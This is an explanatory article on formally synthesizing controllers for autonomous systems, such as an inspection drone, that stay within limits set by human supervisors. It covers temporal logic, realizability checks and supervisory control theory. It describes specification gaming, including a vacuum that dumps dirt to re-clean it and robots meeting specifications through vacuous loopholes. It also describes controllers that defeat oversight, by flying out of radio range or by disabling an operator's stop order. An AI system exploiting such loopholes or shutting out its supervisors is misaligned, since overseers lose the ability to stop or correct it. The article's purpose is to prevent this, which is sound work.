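# Correct-by-construction design of autonomous systems that stay within limits set by human supervisors

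## What a correctness guarantee covers and what a human-set limit adds

A system is correct by construction when its designers derive it from a formal specification (a mathematical statement of required behaviour) using a method that also proves it meets the specification. Designers more commonly build a system first and look for errors afterwards. Computer scientists developed the idea of correctness by construction for ordinary programs in the 1960s and 1970s, and engineers now apply it to autonomous systems, meaning robots, vehicles and other machines that choose their own actions.

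Autonomous systems usually work under a supervisor, the person or group entitled to set, change or withdraw their limits. A limit is any bound on behaviour that the supervisor sets, such as an area to keep out of, a top speed or an order to stop. A system with a correctness proof may still break its supervisor's limits, because the proof covers only one written specification under one set of assumptions about the world. The supervisor can word a limit badly, change it during operation or lose contact with the system.

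### Deriving a system from its specification

Early work on program correctness tried to prove that a finished algorithm met its specification. Dijkstra (1968), in *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness*, started from the specification instead. In the paper's example, a producer puts portions of data into a buffer while a consumer, running at the same time, takes them out. The consumer must never take from an empty buffer, so if n is the number of portions in the buffer, n ≥ 0 must always hold. Only removing a portion when n = 0 can break this requirement, so the program must postpone removal in that case. Dijkstra identified this case by inspecting the formula, before finishing the program.

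A later paper turned the approach into a calculus. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, derives a program that sets m to the larger of two numbers x and y. The required end state is

(m = x or m = y) and m ≥ x and m ≥ y.

An obvious first try is to set m to x. Substituting x for m in the formula leaves only one part that could be false, x ≥ y. This is the weakest condition that guarantees the step gives the right result, so it becomes the step's guard, the test that must succeed before the step runs. For the case where y is larger, the same calculation for setting m to y gives the guard y ≥ x. The two guards together cover every pair of numbers, so the program and its proof are both complete.

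Dijkstra called this a calculus and not an algorithm because loops still require a person to invent the right invariant (a condition that stays true on every pass). Church had posed the fully automatic version, called the synthesis problem, earlier, in 1957. *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) gives the modern statement, which is to construct a program that is correct for a given specification or determine that no such program exists. Verification needs an implementation to check, whereas synthesis leaves no manual implementation work once the specification is complete (*Reactive Synthesis*, 2018).

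For autonomous systems, the part to synthesize is the controller, the rule that picks the next command from what the system has observed so far. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) describes the procedure. The designer supplies a model of the machine in its surroundings and a formula for the required behaviour, and software computes a controller under which the formula holds whatever the environment does within the model. As with the buffer, the method finds the situations in which an otherwise permissible action would break the requirement, and blocks the action there.

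### Specifications, traces, safety and liveness

Suppose a drone inspects tanks and pipes in an industrial yard. Its operator, the supervisor, draws no-go areas on a map, moves them during the flight as crews and vehicles come and go, and can order the drone to stop at any time.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) includes in a system's specification both the requirements on the system and the assumptions about whatever affects its behaviour but is outside its control. For the drone, the requirements might be to stay out of the no-go areas, inspect every tank and land when ordered. The assumptions might be that the wind stays below 12 metres per second, the position reading is accurate to within a metre and the radio link delivers an order within half a second.

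One complete run of the drone, written as a sequence of states, is a trace. Many requirements are true or false of each trace taken alone, and these fall into two types that Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, traces to a paper of 1977. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. Write P for the set of traces that satisfy the property:

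- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. The bad thing happens at an identifiable point and is irremediable.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that puts the whole trace in P. However badly things have gone so far, the good thing can still happen.

"Defining Liveness" (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) proves that every property defined as a set of executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a designer who can handle both kinds can handle any such property.

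The distinction between safety and liveness properties matters for the operator's stop order. "After a stop order the drone eventually lands" is a liveness property, and a drone still in the air an hour later has not violated it, because it might yet land. "The drone lands within ten seconds of a stop order" is a safety property, and an observer can detect a violation once the ten seconds have passed. A useful stop order therefore needs a deadline. Safety properties alone are not enough, because a drone that never takes off satisfies "never enter a no-go area". The requirement to inspect every tank rules out that behavior.

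### The form of the theorem and the ways it fails

A correctness proof for such a system establishes an implication. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2015) gives its form as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the same formula, and both documents describe two ways a verified system can still turn out badly. The assumptions φ may be false in the real world, or the requirements ψ may not be what people wanted. These problems can also combine, because a requirement that is harmless while φ holds may lead to harm if the system keeps satisfying it after φ fails.

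When φ is false, the theorem is still true, as is any implication with a false premise, but it gives no information about what the system will do. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provides good evidence of how often this happens in carefully proved software. It reports 16 bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the proved code to the network and the disk, three in the verification tools and two in the specifications. One server crashed because its unverified network code assumed that a single call to the operating system would always return a client's whole request. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols, which are notoriously difficult to get right and have many bugs in mature unverified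 systems. Three prototypes are a small sample, but all the bugs found in them were in parts that the proofs depended on and did not cover.

The same thing happened in 2026 with a compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in the proof language Lean. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing the program with about 105 million automated runs. The proved code had no memory errors, but the tests exposed a memory overflow in Lean's own runtime, which every Lean proof assumes is correct, and a crash in a file parser that nobody had verified.

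For a physical machine, the largest assumption may be that the machine behaves like its model. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that guarantees apply to the model, not the actual system. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), on software that serves as a medical device, lists the argument linking a model to the real software among the gaps that remain after a proof. Checking the model against other descriptions of the same world gives only limited help. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) reports a defect of a kind where the environment model, the code and the emulator can all agree with one another but not with reality. A test against the production sandbox revealed it.

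A wrong ψ causes a different sort of failure, because the system can behave in unwelcome ways even when every assumption is true. The survey's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. *claimcheck* (2026) gives an example of a smaller mistake, in which the requirement is to sort a list but the specification demands only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. A verifier cannot catch this kind of mistake, because it has no information about what people wanted beyond the specification.

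A further proof cannot close the gap either because, as Russell and colleagues observe, "desirable" has no separate formal definition against which anyone could check ψ. The problem grows as AI writes more of the code. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that developers who accept generated code with little or no review lose the traditional safeguard against such errors, which leaves the specification as the only scalable check on whether the code does what they meant.

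The survey sorts research on these failures into four areas. Verification is the proof that φ implies ψ ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity concerns unwanted behaviour in a system that meets its formal requirements ("Did I build the right system?"). Security is the prevention of deliberate manipulation by unauthorized parties. It bears directly on φ because any attack on a proved system has to contradict at least one of the proof's hypotheses. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) makes this point and calls it a good heuristic for attackers. Someone who wants to steer the drone into a no-go area, for example, could start with the assumption about its position reading. *Igloo* (2020), which presents a method for verifying distributed systems, notes that formal proof cannot eliminate some assumptions, such as the model of what an attacker can do.

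The last area is control, meaning human control over the system once it is operating. It addresses the question "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" This question applies when something in the other three areas has already gone wrong, which is when supervisors most need their limits.

### Why a supervisor's limit asks for more

The theorem covers only the ψ for which it was proved. If the drone's operator draws a new no-go area in the afternoon, a proof about the morning's map does not cover it. Designers can make the map an input, so that ψ becomes "at every moment, stay out of whatever areas are now in force", but no controller can satisfy that for every possible change. A drone that flies at 10 metres per second and can slow by 5 metres per second each second needs 10 metres to stop, so it will cross a boundary drawn 4 metres ahead of it. Either ψ has to allow some time for leaving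 a new area, which weakens the limit, or φ has to rule out such changes, in which case the guarantee depends on the supervisor not making them.

A limit also has to hold when ψ is badly written, since that is much of the reason for having one. Suppose ψ requires the drone to land at the nearest pad when it receives a stop order, and a maintenance crew is working on that pad. The drone will meet its specification and endanger the crew. The operator needs an order that takes precedence over the rest of ψ, and the drone must not work against it (researchers call this disposition corrigibility). The problem of validity remains, because somebody still has to write down what obeying the operator means and can get that wrong too. But a short rule such as "bring forward speed to zero within three seconds of the order" is much easier to get right than a complete description of a good inspection.

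The hardest difference concerns how the theorem treats the supervisor. Synthesis methods model people as part of the environment. Yin and colleagues give the example of a robot in a workspace where passengers move about freely. The model treats the passengers as agents outside the robot's control, and the controller must cope with anything they might do. This is reasonable for passers-by, but a drone's operator gives it orders and gets most of their knowledge of the flight from it. Unlike the wind, the operator's next decision therefore depends on what the drone transmits.

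So the system can affect whether its own assumptions hold. Suppose the route planner picks the shortest path, which runs behind a steel tank that blocks the radio. The operator sends a stop order and it never arrives. "The drone obeys every stop order that it receives" is true of this trace, because the drone received none. The proof is correct and nobody designed the drone to evade its operator, but the operator has lost the ability to intervene, and a trace does not show an ability that nobody uses. Yin and colleagues mention a similar requirement, that a robot should at every instant have an exit path to a safe region without having to take it, and note that properties of single traces cannot express it.

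### What a full guarantee would need

The drone is certain to stay inside its operator's limits only if several conditions all hold. An ordinary proof that φ implies ψ establishes one of them, that the limit is enforced as written. The other conditions are either assumed in φ or left out of the proof.

1. The specification states the limit faithfully. An operator who draws a line around a tank means the whole aircraft, rotors included, and a formula about the drone's centre point would let the rotors cross.
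2. The system enforces the limit in all the conditions that the assumptions allow, even if the part that chooses the route is a neural network that nobody has verified.
3. The operator can change the limit in flight, and the drone passes from the old map to the new one without an interval in which neither is in force.
4. The drone does not shut the operator out, whether by flying out of radio range or by completing a manoeuvre before an order could take effect.
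5. The drone does not mislead the operator. If the screen shows where the drone was five seconds ago, the next no-go area may go in the wrong place.
6. The operator is able to act, which takes attention and time. Someone in charge of twelve drones may have neither.
7. The assumptions are true, those about wind, sensors and radio and also those about the operator. If the proof takes it for granted that the operator answers an alarm within four seconds, only observation of operators at work can show whether they do.

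## Writing a supervisor's limit as a formal specification

Suppose the operator of the inspection drone says, "Keep out of the loading bay while people are there unless I clear you." A human colleague could follow this instruction and ask about unusual cases as they came up, but a synthesis program needs a formula before the flight. Several reasonable formulas fit the instruction, and they allow different flights.

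### Temporal logic

A common language for such formulas is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if... then" (→). A formula is true or false of a trace, starting from a given state:

- G x ("always") means that x holds now and in every later state.
- F x ("eventually") means that x holds now or in at least one later state.
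- X x ("next") means that x holds in the next state.
- x U y ("until") means that y holds now or later, and x holds in every state before that.

The until operator requires y to happen at some point. A weaker version, x W y, is also true if y never happens and x holds forever.

LTL can express the order of states, but not clock time or measured quantities. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds both by putting time limits on the operators and comparing measurements with numbers. For example, F≤10 x means that x holds at some moment in the next 10 seconds, so "the drone lands within ten seconds of a stop order" becomes G(stop → F≤10 (height = 0)).

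### Three formulas for one sentence

Let *bay* be true when the drone is in the loading bay, *people* when anyone is there, and *clear* when the operator is signalling clearance. Here are three translations of the operator's sentence, with the result of applying each to two runs.

In the midday return, the operator signals clearance throughout a morning visit, and the drone works beside the crew and leaves. At noon the crew is in the bay again, and the drone flies in although the operator signals nothing. In the late arrival, the drone enters an empty bay, a worker walks in, and the drone continues its inspection although nobody has given clearance.

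| Name | Formula | Midday return | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment-by-moment | G((people ∧ ¬clear) → ¬bay) | violates | violates |
| One-clearance | (people → ¬bay) W clear | satisfies | violates |
| No-entry | G((¬bay ∧ people ∧ ¬clear) → X ¬bay) | violates | satisfies |

Under the one-clearance formula, the morning's signal lifts the ban permanently. The no-entry formula restricts only flying in, so a drone that is already inside may stay all day. The drone violates the moment-by-moment formula the instant the worker appears, before it can react.

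The operator probably wants the drone to leave promptly in the late arrival. If d is the drone's distance in metres outside the edge of the bay, an STL version is G((people ∧ ¬clear) → F≤20 (d > 0)), which gives the drone 20 seconds to get out, a figure the operator never mentioned. A drone could satisfy this formula by leaving for a second every 20 seconds and coming straight back, so the designer needs both this formula and the no-entry formula to express the operator's one sentence.

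### How well people write and read the formulas

Even people with training often get these translations wrong. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after a robot-planning talk in which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to LTL. They used a class of 90 logic students to find out which questions caused trouble, then gave the most revealing ones to 57 more students, 29 researchers who had met LTL before, and 11 students who reasoned aloud. When translating English into LTL, both later groups of students got 47% of answers wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong. Error rates were lower for translating LTL into English, at 23% and 24% for the two student groups and 15% for the researchers.

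The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". Without the G in front, the drone's formula (people ∧ ¬clear) → ¬bay constrains only the first state of the run. A drone that starts the day on its pad satisfies it immediately and can then fly anywhere. When reading formulas, half of the 57 students confused U with W. Writing U instead of W in the one-clearance formula would require the drone to guarantee that the operator eventually gives clearance, which it can't do.

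Supervisors who cannot write a formula may also have trouble checking one. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 positions in a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with an STL specification for the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, where random guessing would give about 33%. Putting the formula into indented English or a decision tree did not significantly change their accuracy, although they preferred the English.

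Participants tended to approve specifications. They did fairly well on valid ones, but when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. This is the worse error when specifying a limit, because the supervisor approves a formula that permits what they wanted to prevent. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they find one good plan, when the task is to rule out every bad one. Participants familiar with formal methods scored only slightly higher (a rank correlation of 0.28) and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

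In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people check more carefully. They gave 55 adults a similar game with only two answers, valid or invalid. Some participants had to support each answer with example routes, three winning ones for "valid" or one losing one for "invalid", and for some of these participants the software also checked that the routes obeyed the specification. Overall accuracy was 65%, against 50% for guessing. The groups who drew routes scored 66% and 67% and the control group 62%, which is not a significant difference, though drawing routes roughly doubled the time participants spent.

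Both experiments tested mostly members of the public on an invented game in a single session. An operator who knows the yard and has checked hundreds of limits might do much better. But real specifications are longer, and an operator's intentions are harder to define than the goal of winning a game. I would not base a safety case on a supervisor having read and agreed to the formula.

### What software can check before anyone builds the system

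A program can detect some mistakes in a specification without human judgement. One is inconsistency, which means that no trace satisfies the whole specification. Greenman and colleagues found that people describing a panel of lights commonly wrote G(red) U ¬red. A red light that must stay on forever can never go off, so this formula is true only if the light is off at the start. If the specification also says that the light starts on, it is inconsistent.

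Realizability is a stronger condition than consistency because it requires a controller that can meet the specification whatever the environment does within the assumptions. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues show the difference with two driving rules from Singapore's official handbooks. One advises a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and the other prohibits crossing a solid double white line. A car can usually obey both, so they are consistent. But if someone has parked badly beside a double line in a narrow lane, a car that has to get past must break one of them. A specification that contains both rules and also requires the car to arrive is therefore unrealizable, unless the assumptions rule out such parking. The drone has the same difficulty if its operator combines the moment-by-moment formula with an order to inspect a tank inside the bay, because a worker could walk in at any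 time. A failed check is useful because it prompts the designer to consider which requirement should give way.

A formula can also be satisfied trivially, which researchers call vacuous satisfaction. For example, "If people are in the bay, stay out" is true of every flight on which a broken detector never reports anyone. Assumptions can be vacuously satisfied too. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes a case encountered while generating controllers for robots.

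Their software takes a description of a robot's abilities and its task, writes the specification, synthesizes a controller and converts it into a program the robot can run. They tried it on a river-crossing puzzle, a quadcopter, and simple and more complicated versions of both a coffee machine and a simulated robot that fetches groceries, for a total of six comparisons.

Any of a robot's actions can fail, and if one can fail forever, no controller can guarantee that the robot will finish the task. A specification can address this by assuming that repeated attempts eventually succeed. Conner and colleagues wrote this assumption as GF(attempt → X success), meaning that there are infinitely many steps at which the robot either isn't attempting the action or is about to succeed. But the grocery robot has to log each failure before it tries again. It isn't attempting anything during the logging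 step, so the assumption holds even if every attempt fails, and therefore doesn't rule out permanent failure. The specification was unrealizable for the river puzzle and both versions of the grocery robot.

The obvious repair was a flag that stays on from the first attempt until the action succeeds. Adding the flag to the assumption made the specification realizable. But Conner and colleagues also ran an auditor, a program that searches the finished controller for loops from which it can never reach its goal, and it found at least one in each of the 44 trials of the simpler grocery robot. In one of these loops, the robot keeps trying to put an item down and never again tries to move. The controller still meets its specification because never again trying to move makes the assumption false. Maoz and Ringert analyse this loophole in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*.

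The 44 trials are variants of a single task, with two ways of encoding the robot's actions and 22 orderings of the variables, so they are weak evidence of how common such loops are in general. The auditor also found the defect in the harder grocery task and in the quadcopter, but not in the coffee machine or the river puzzle. Only one formulation gave usable controllers in all six comparisons. It drops the assumption and requires that, infinitely often, either the robot reaches its goal or an attempt fails. Those controllers all passed the audit, and two of them flew the quadcopter, which landed as intended when it lost its position signal. However, this formulation gives a weaker guarantee, because a robot whose attempts keep failing forever satisfies the requirement without ever finishing.

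### Why the checks cannot settle what the supervisor meant

All three loading-bay formulas pass the checks for consistency and realizability, because a drone that never enters the bay satisfies each of them. They aren't vacuous either, since people do use the bay. The two runs in the table show that no two of the formulas are equivalent, so at most one can be what the operator meant. The checks cannot determine which one, if any, because they don't take the operator's intention as an input.

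*Specification Engineering*, a report on a research seminar by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, calls producing good specifications a longstanding problem. One promising approach is to show people what a specification permits. *Validating the Correctness of Reactive Systems Specifications Through Systematic Exploration* (Ma'ayan, Maoz and Rozi, 2022) presents a method that synthesizes a controller from the draft specification and runs it through a small set of scenarios for the engineer to review. Defects often depend on a few features interacting, so the scenarios cover every reachable combination of values for chosen groups of variables. For the drone, one scenario might combine people in the bay with a low battery. Ma'ayan, Maoz and Rozi evaluated the method by mutation, planting small errors in benchmark specifications from the literature and checking whether the scenarios exposed them.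 Conner and colleagues describe related work by Maoz and colleagues that generates scenarios to show what each element of a specification does, and finds unnecessary variables and duplicated passages.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) lets the user avoid formulas altogether. The program starts from a few runs that the user has labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and lists every formula up to a certain size that is consistent with the labels. It takes the smallest as its current guess, picks another from the list, and constructs a run that one formula accepts and the other rejects. The user labels that run, and the program deletes every formula that contradicts the label. If it can find no such run, the two formulas mean the same thing, and it discards the second without asking the user.

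In their example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one point the program's guess required only that a delivery come sometime after each pickup. The program asked the simulated user about a run with two pickups and then a delivery, the user rejected it, and the program switched to the right formula. It needed 16 labels in all with a plain-English hint that the object should be delivered after a pickup, and 20 without the hint.

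The program found all 36 target formulas when it compared all the rival formulas, and needed fewer than seven labels on average beyond an initial ten. Roy and Huang prove that this comparison always finds the target if the target is among the formulas the program considers and every label is correct. The experiments used a simulated user who never mislabels a run, so they don't show how well the method works with a tired or undecided user. The method also cannot find a limit that depends on something missing from its vocabulary, such as whether the people in the bay are wearing helmets.

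Even so, this seems to me a better use of a supervisor's time than reading logic. The program would present runs like the midday return, and the operator wouldn't need to know what W means to say whether the drone should have gone in. The same question would also test a formula that a language model had drafted from the operator's words.

### Who may set a limit, how far it reaches and when it ends

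The symbol *clear* stands for a person's decision, and the operator's sentence leaves most of that decision unstated. The "I" in "Unless I clear you" could mean one particular person or whoever is on duty. If the operator goes off shift at noon, the specification must define whether the morning's clearance ends then too. A workable definition might make *clear* true only when the drone receives an authenticated message from the person currently logged in as its operator. The clearance also needs a scope, since it might apply to one drone or all twelve, to the whole bay or just the north end, and to the crew there now or anyone who arrives later.

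The formula can specify how long a clearance lasts. If a is the number of seconds since the last clearance, then G((people ∧ bay) → a ≤ 600) makes each clearance last ten minutes, so the operator no longer has to signal continuously and a single signal doesn't lift the ban forever. Because the expiry time is known in advance, the drone can plan to be outside by then. The operator may also withdraw the clearance early, without warning, so the specification has to allow time for leaving, as it does when a worker walks in.

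Permissions should probably expire by default, while prohibitions should last until somebody with the authority withdraws them. If a forgotten permission expires, the drone only loses some time by staying out of a place it could have entered, but it may fly into a crane if a forgotten prohibition expires.

If the site's safety officer can also set limits, the officer and the operator may disagree. If the operator permits the drone to enter the bay and the officer forbids it, the drone can respect both by staying out, because a permission doesn't require it to enter. But if the operator orders it to land in the bay within 60 seconds and the officer forbids it to enter, it cannot obey both. A specification that requires the drone to obey both supervisors is unrealizable because they could give those orders at the same time.

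The designer can write the officer's precedence into the operator's order as G((land ∧ ¬ban) → F≤60 (landed ∨ ban)). This makes a landing order binding only if no ban is in force when it arrives, and a later ban releases the drone from the order. The simpler formula G((land ∧ ¬ban) → F≤60 landed) fails if the officer imposes a ban 30 seconds after the order, because the drone must still land.

Instead of rank, the specification could give priority to the latest instruction or the most restrictive one. Suppose the officer bans the drone from the bay at two o'clock and the operator allows it in at five past. The drone may enter if the latest instruction has priority, but must stay out under the other two rules. If the operator sets the ban and the officer later lifts it, the drone may enter under both rank and recency, but must stay out under the most restrictive rule until the operator agrees.

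Favouring the more restrictive order is usually the cautious choice for stop orders, because anyone who sees danger can halt the drone without proving their rank. But it also lets anyone with access ground the drone for as long as they like. And it gives no answer when one supervisor orders the drone to land and another orders it to stay in the air, since neither order is more restrictive. Someone has to decide such cases before the flight, and the supervisors' employers are entitled to do so, not the engineer writing the formula.

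## Computing a controller that stays inside the limit

Once the operator's limit is a formula, a synthesis program can look for a controller that satisfies it. Computer scientists treat the search as a game between the environment and the controller. At each step the environment picks the inputs, such as the wind, the movements of people and the operator's orders, and then the controller picks the outputs, such as a change of speed. The specification is realizable exactly when the controller has a winning strategy. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) shows how to turn that strategy into a finished controller. The environment is treated as an opponent, even though it need not be hostile, so that the controller works in every case the assumptions about the environment allow.

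### Safety games and the winning region

In a safety game, the controller wins by never leaving a set of allowed states. The algorithm works backwards from failure:

1. Start with the set of all allowed states.
2. Remove each state from which the environment has some move that leaves the controller no reply inside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 on the smaller set until a pass removes nothing.

If W is the current set, one pass replaces it with

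W′ = {s in W : for every input x there is an output y that leads from s into W}.

Because the number of states is finite, the passes eventually end, and the remaining states form the winning region. In each of these states, the controller has at least one output that keeps it in the region, since otherwise the last pass would have removed the state. It can choose any such output. No controller can guarantee staying within the limit from the other states. The environment can force a violation in one step from a state removed in the first pass, in at most two steps from a state removed in the second, and so on.

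Suppose the inspection drone is flying along a straight corridor towards a no-go area that starts at position 6. The drone cannot reverse. Its position is a whole number from 0 to 5 and its speed is a whole number from 0 to 3, which gives 24 states. At each step, the controller raises the speed by 1, lowers it by 1 or leaves it unchanged, and the position then increases by the new speed.

At position 4 and speed 3, written (4,3), the hardest braking slows the drone to speed 2 and takes it to position 6. Braking from (5,3) takes it to position 7, and braking from (5,2) takes it to position 6. The first pass therefore removes these three states. The second pass removes (3,3), because braking there leads to (5,2), which is short of the boundary but has already been removed. The third pass removes nothing. From (2,3), for example, the drone can brake to (4,2), then to (5,1), and then stop at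 position 5. The remaining 20 states form the winning region.

A simpler program might veto only commands that would take the drone into the no-go area at the next step. It would let a drone at (3,2) hold its speed and reach (5,2), where every command violates the limit.

### What a stop order costs

So far the environment has had no moves, but now the operator can order a stop at any step, and the drone must be at rest within two steps of the order. The program adds a countdown to each state to record whether an order is pending and how many steps the drone has left. A drone at speed 2 can brake to 1 and then to 0, but a drone at speed 3 is still moving after two steps. Because an order could arrive at any step, the controller must never let the drone reach speed 3, so the program removes the three remaining states at that speed. This leaves 17 states with no order pending.

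| Speed | Pos. 0 | Pos. 1 | Pos. 2 | Pos. 3 | Pos. 4 | Pos. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | stop order | stop order | stop order | pass 2 | pass 1 | pass 1 |
| 2 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | pass 1 |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

The drone's top speed therefore falls from 3 to 2, even far from any boundary and on flights when the operator never sends an order. This corridor is too short to show the resulting delay, since a drone that starts from rest in it has no room to reach speed 3 safely anyway. The stop order only rules out entering the corridor at speed 3. Over 60 positions, starting and finishing at rest, the drone needs 23 steps with a top speed of 3 and 32 steps with a top speed of 2.

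The drone takes one step to lose each unit of speed, so a deadline of k steps limits it to speed k. A three-step deadline would leave all 20 states here, while a one-step deadline would leave 12. A designer can give the operator these figures before anyone sets the deadline, which seems better than letting the operator discover later why the drone is slow.

### Supervisory control theory

Control engineers arrived at much the same calculation from a different starting point. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham (1989) survey a theory they had begun a few years earlier about systems that generate events on their own. A supervisory controller watches the events and can disable some of them, called controllable events. It cannot prevent uncontrollable events, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet.

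Let L be the set of all event sequences that are physically possible, and K the set that the designer wants to permit. K̄ is the set of all beginnings of sequences in K, and Σu is the set of uncontrollable events. K is controllable if

K̄Σu ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

To check this, take any beginning of a permitted sequence and add an uncontrollable event that could happen next. The result must also be the beginning of a permitted sequence. If it isn't, the system can leave K through an event that nobody can prevent, so no supervisory controller can enforce K as it stands.

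The designer can then enforce a controllable part of K instead. The union of two controllable sets is controllable, so K has a single largest controllable part (which may be empty). A supervisory controller that enforces this part is the least restrictive possible, because it disables an event only where allowing that event could lead to a violation. Wonham and Ramadge show in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* that, for finite-state systems, this part can be computed by starting with K and cutting it down in a finite number of steps. The safety game shrinks its set of states in the same way.

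Ramadge and Wonham's example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, with separate one-way doors for each animal. The supervisory controller can close every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to get back to where they started. The computed solution lets either animal leave its room first and then shuts the other one in. This turn-taking follows from the two requirements and the door that the controller can't close, without the designer having specified it. Ramadge and Wonham suggest that the animals could stand for autonomous vehicles in a factory.

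A least restrictive controller is valuable for enforcing a supervisor's limit because the drone stays as useful as the limit allows. It also lets another component choose among the permitted actions.

### Why a human order has to be uncontrollable

The designer decides which events are controllable, and a mistake there can defeat the purpose of a limit. For example, the designer might list the operator's stop order as controllable. K contains no run in which a stop order arrives at speed 3, because the drone could not meet the two-step deadline. The controller can therefore keep to K by preventing either speed 3 or the order. The least restrictive supervisory controller keeps all 20 states and disables the stop order whenever the drone is at speed 3. The proof is still valid, but the operator cannot stop the drone at its highest speed. In the finished product, this might be a stop button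 that turns grey or a message that the software discards.

If the stop order is uncontrollable, K fails the condition above. A run that reaches speed 3 is a permitted beginning, and the order could physically come next, but the extended run is not in K̄. The calculation therefore removes speed 3 and does not disable the order.

A designer can make the same mistake in the environment assumptions. Assuming that the operator never orders a stop at speed 3 brings the three states back, but the proof no longer covers such an order. Bloem and colleagues' lift example makes a similar assumption, which is harmless for a lift. The specification correctly treats the call buttons as environment inputs, but it assumes that nobody can withdraw a request before the lift arrives. A drone operator needs to be able to cancel an order, so a designer who copied the pattern would have to drop that assumption.

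### Forcing events and combining limits

The classical supervisory controller can prevent events but cannot make them happen. Preventing a drone from accelerating toward a boundary is not enough, because the drone has to brake before its momentum carries it across. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) lets the controller force some events to pre-empt uncontrollable ones, and shows that a least restrictive solution still exists. The safety game doesn't need this addition because its controller picks a command at every step.

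Supervisors often set several limits at once. If every beginning of a permitted run is itself permitted, as with a no-go area, Ramadge and Wonham show that the designer can compute a supervisory controller for each limit and run them side by side, allowing an event only if all of them allow it. The combination permits the same behaviour as a single supervisory controller computed for all the limits together, and usually takes less computation. But it may leave the system with no permitted event, so the designer still has to check for this. A factory machine in that situation can often wait, but a drone may be flying fast between two no-go areas when one supervisory controller forbids turning left and the other forbids turning right.

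### Tasks, and the cost of the calculation

Adding liveness properties, such as visiting every tank, makes the calculation harder. For full linear temporal logic, the worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. If a formula of length n took 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, going from length 5 to length 6 would raise the number of steps from about 4 billion to about 18 quintillion. According to Bloem and colleagues, this worst-case result gave synthesis a reputation as "hopelessly intractable" and discouraged many practitioners from trying it.

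They study a more manageable fragment called GR(1), short for General Reactivity of rank 1, in which the liveness part of a specification has the form

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ).

For the drone, the left side might be the assumption that the loading bay is empty infinitely often, and the right side might be the requirement that the drone visit each tank infinitely often. Ordinary safety rules, such as which moves are legal, are part of the game itself.

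The algorithm nests three calculations like the one for the safety game. The innermost finds states from which the drone can either get closer to its next tank or wait for as long as an assumption fails, for instance because the bay stays occupied. The middle one ensures that a drone that keeps getting closer arrives after finitely many steps. The outermost keeps only the states from which the drone can go on to the next tank after each arrival, and so cycle through all the tanks forever. The number of steps in the whole calculation is proportional to mnN², where N is the number of states and each step handles a whole set of states at once. Bloem and colleagues used the algorithm to synthesize an arbiter for a commercial computer bus, a realistic industrial design of modest size.

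A drone can also satisfy a GR(1) formula by making its left side false, the same loophole as in the grocery robot example. Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar (2019) show in *On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes* that supervisory control theory rules this out by requiring that the system and its environment can always still meet their liveness conditions together. This requirement adds a fourth nested calculation.

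Quadratic running time is practical only while N is small. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) notes that even full LTL synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of states, and that the doubly exponential part of the running time comes from the formula. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Twelve drones in the corridor, with 24 states each, have about 37 quadrillion joint states, not counting the states needed to model the people in the yard.

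### Turning continuous motion into finite states

A drone has infinitely many possible positions and speeds. The usual approach, which Yin and colleagues call abstraction-based synthesis, replaces the physical system with a finite model, computes a controller for the model, and translates that controller back into commands for the machine. A designer might divide the yard into one-metre cells and the speeds into bands. For each combination of cell, speed band and command, the program then works out every cell and band the drone could be in one step later. When there are several, the environment determines which one occurs.

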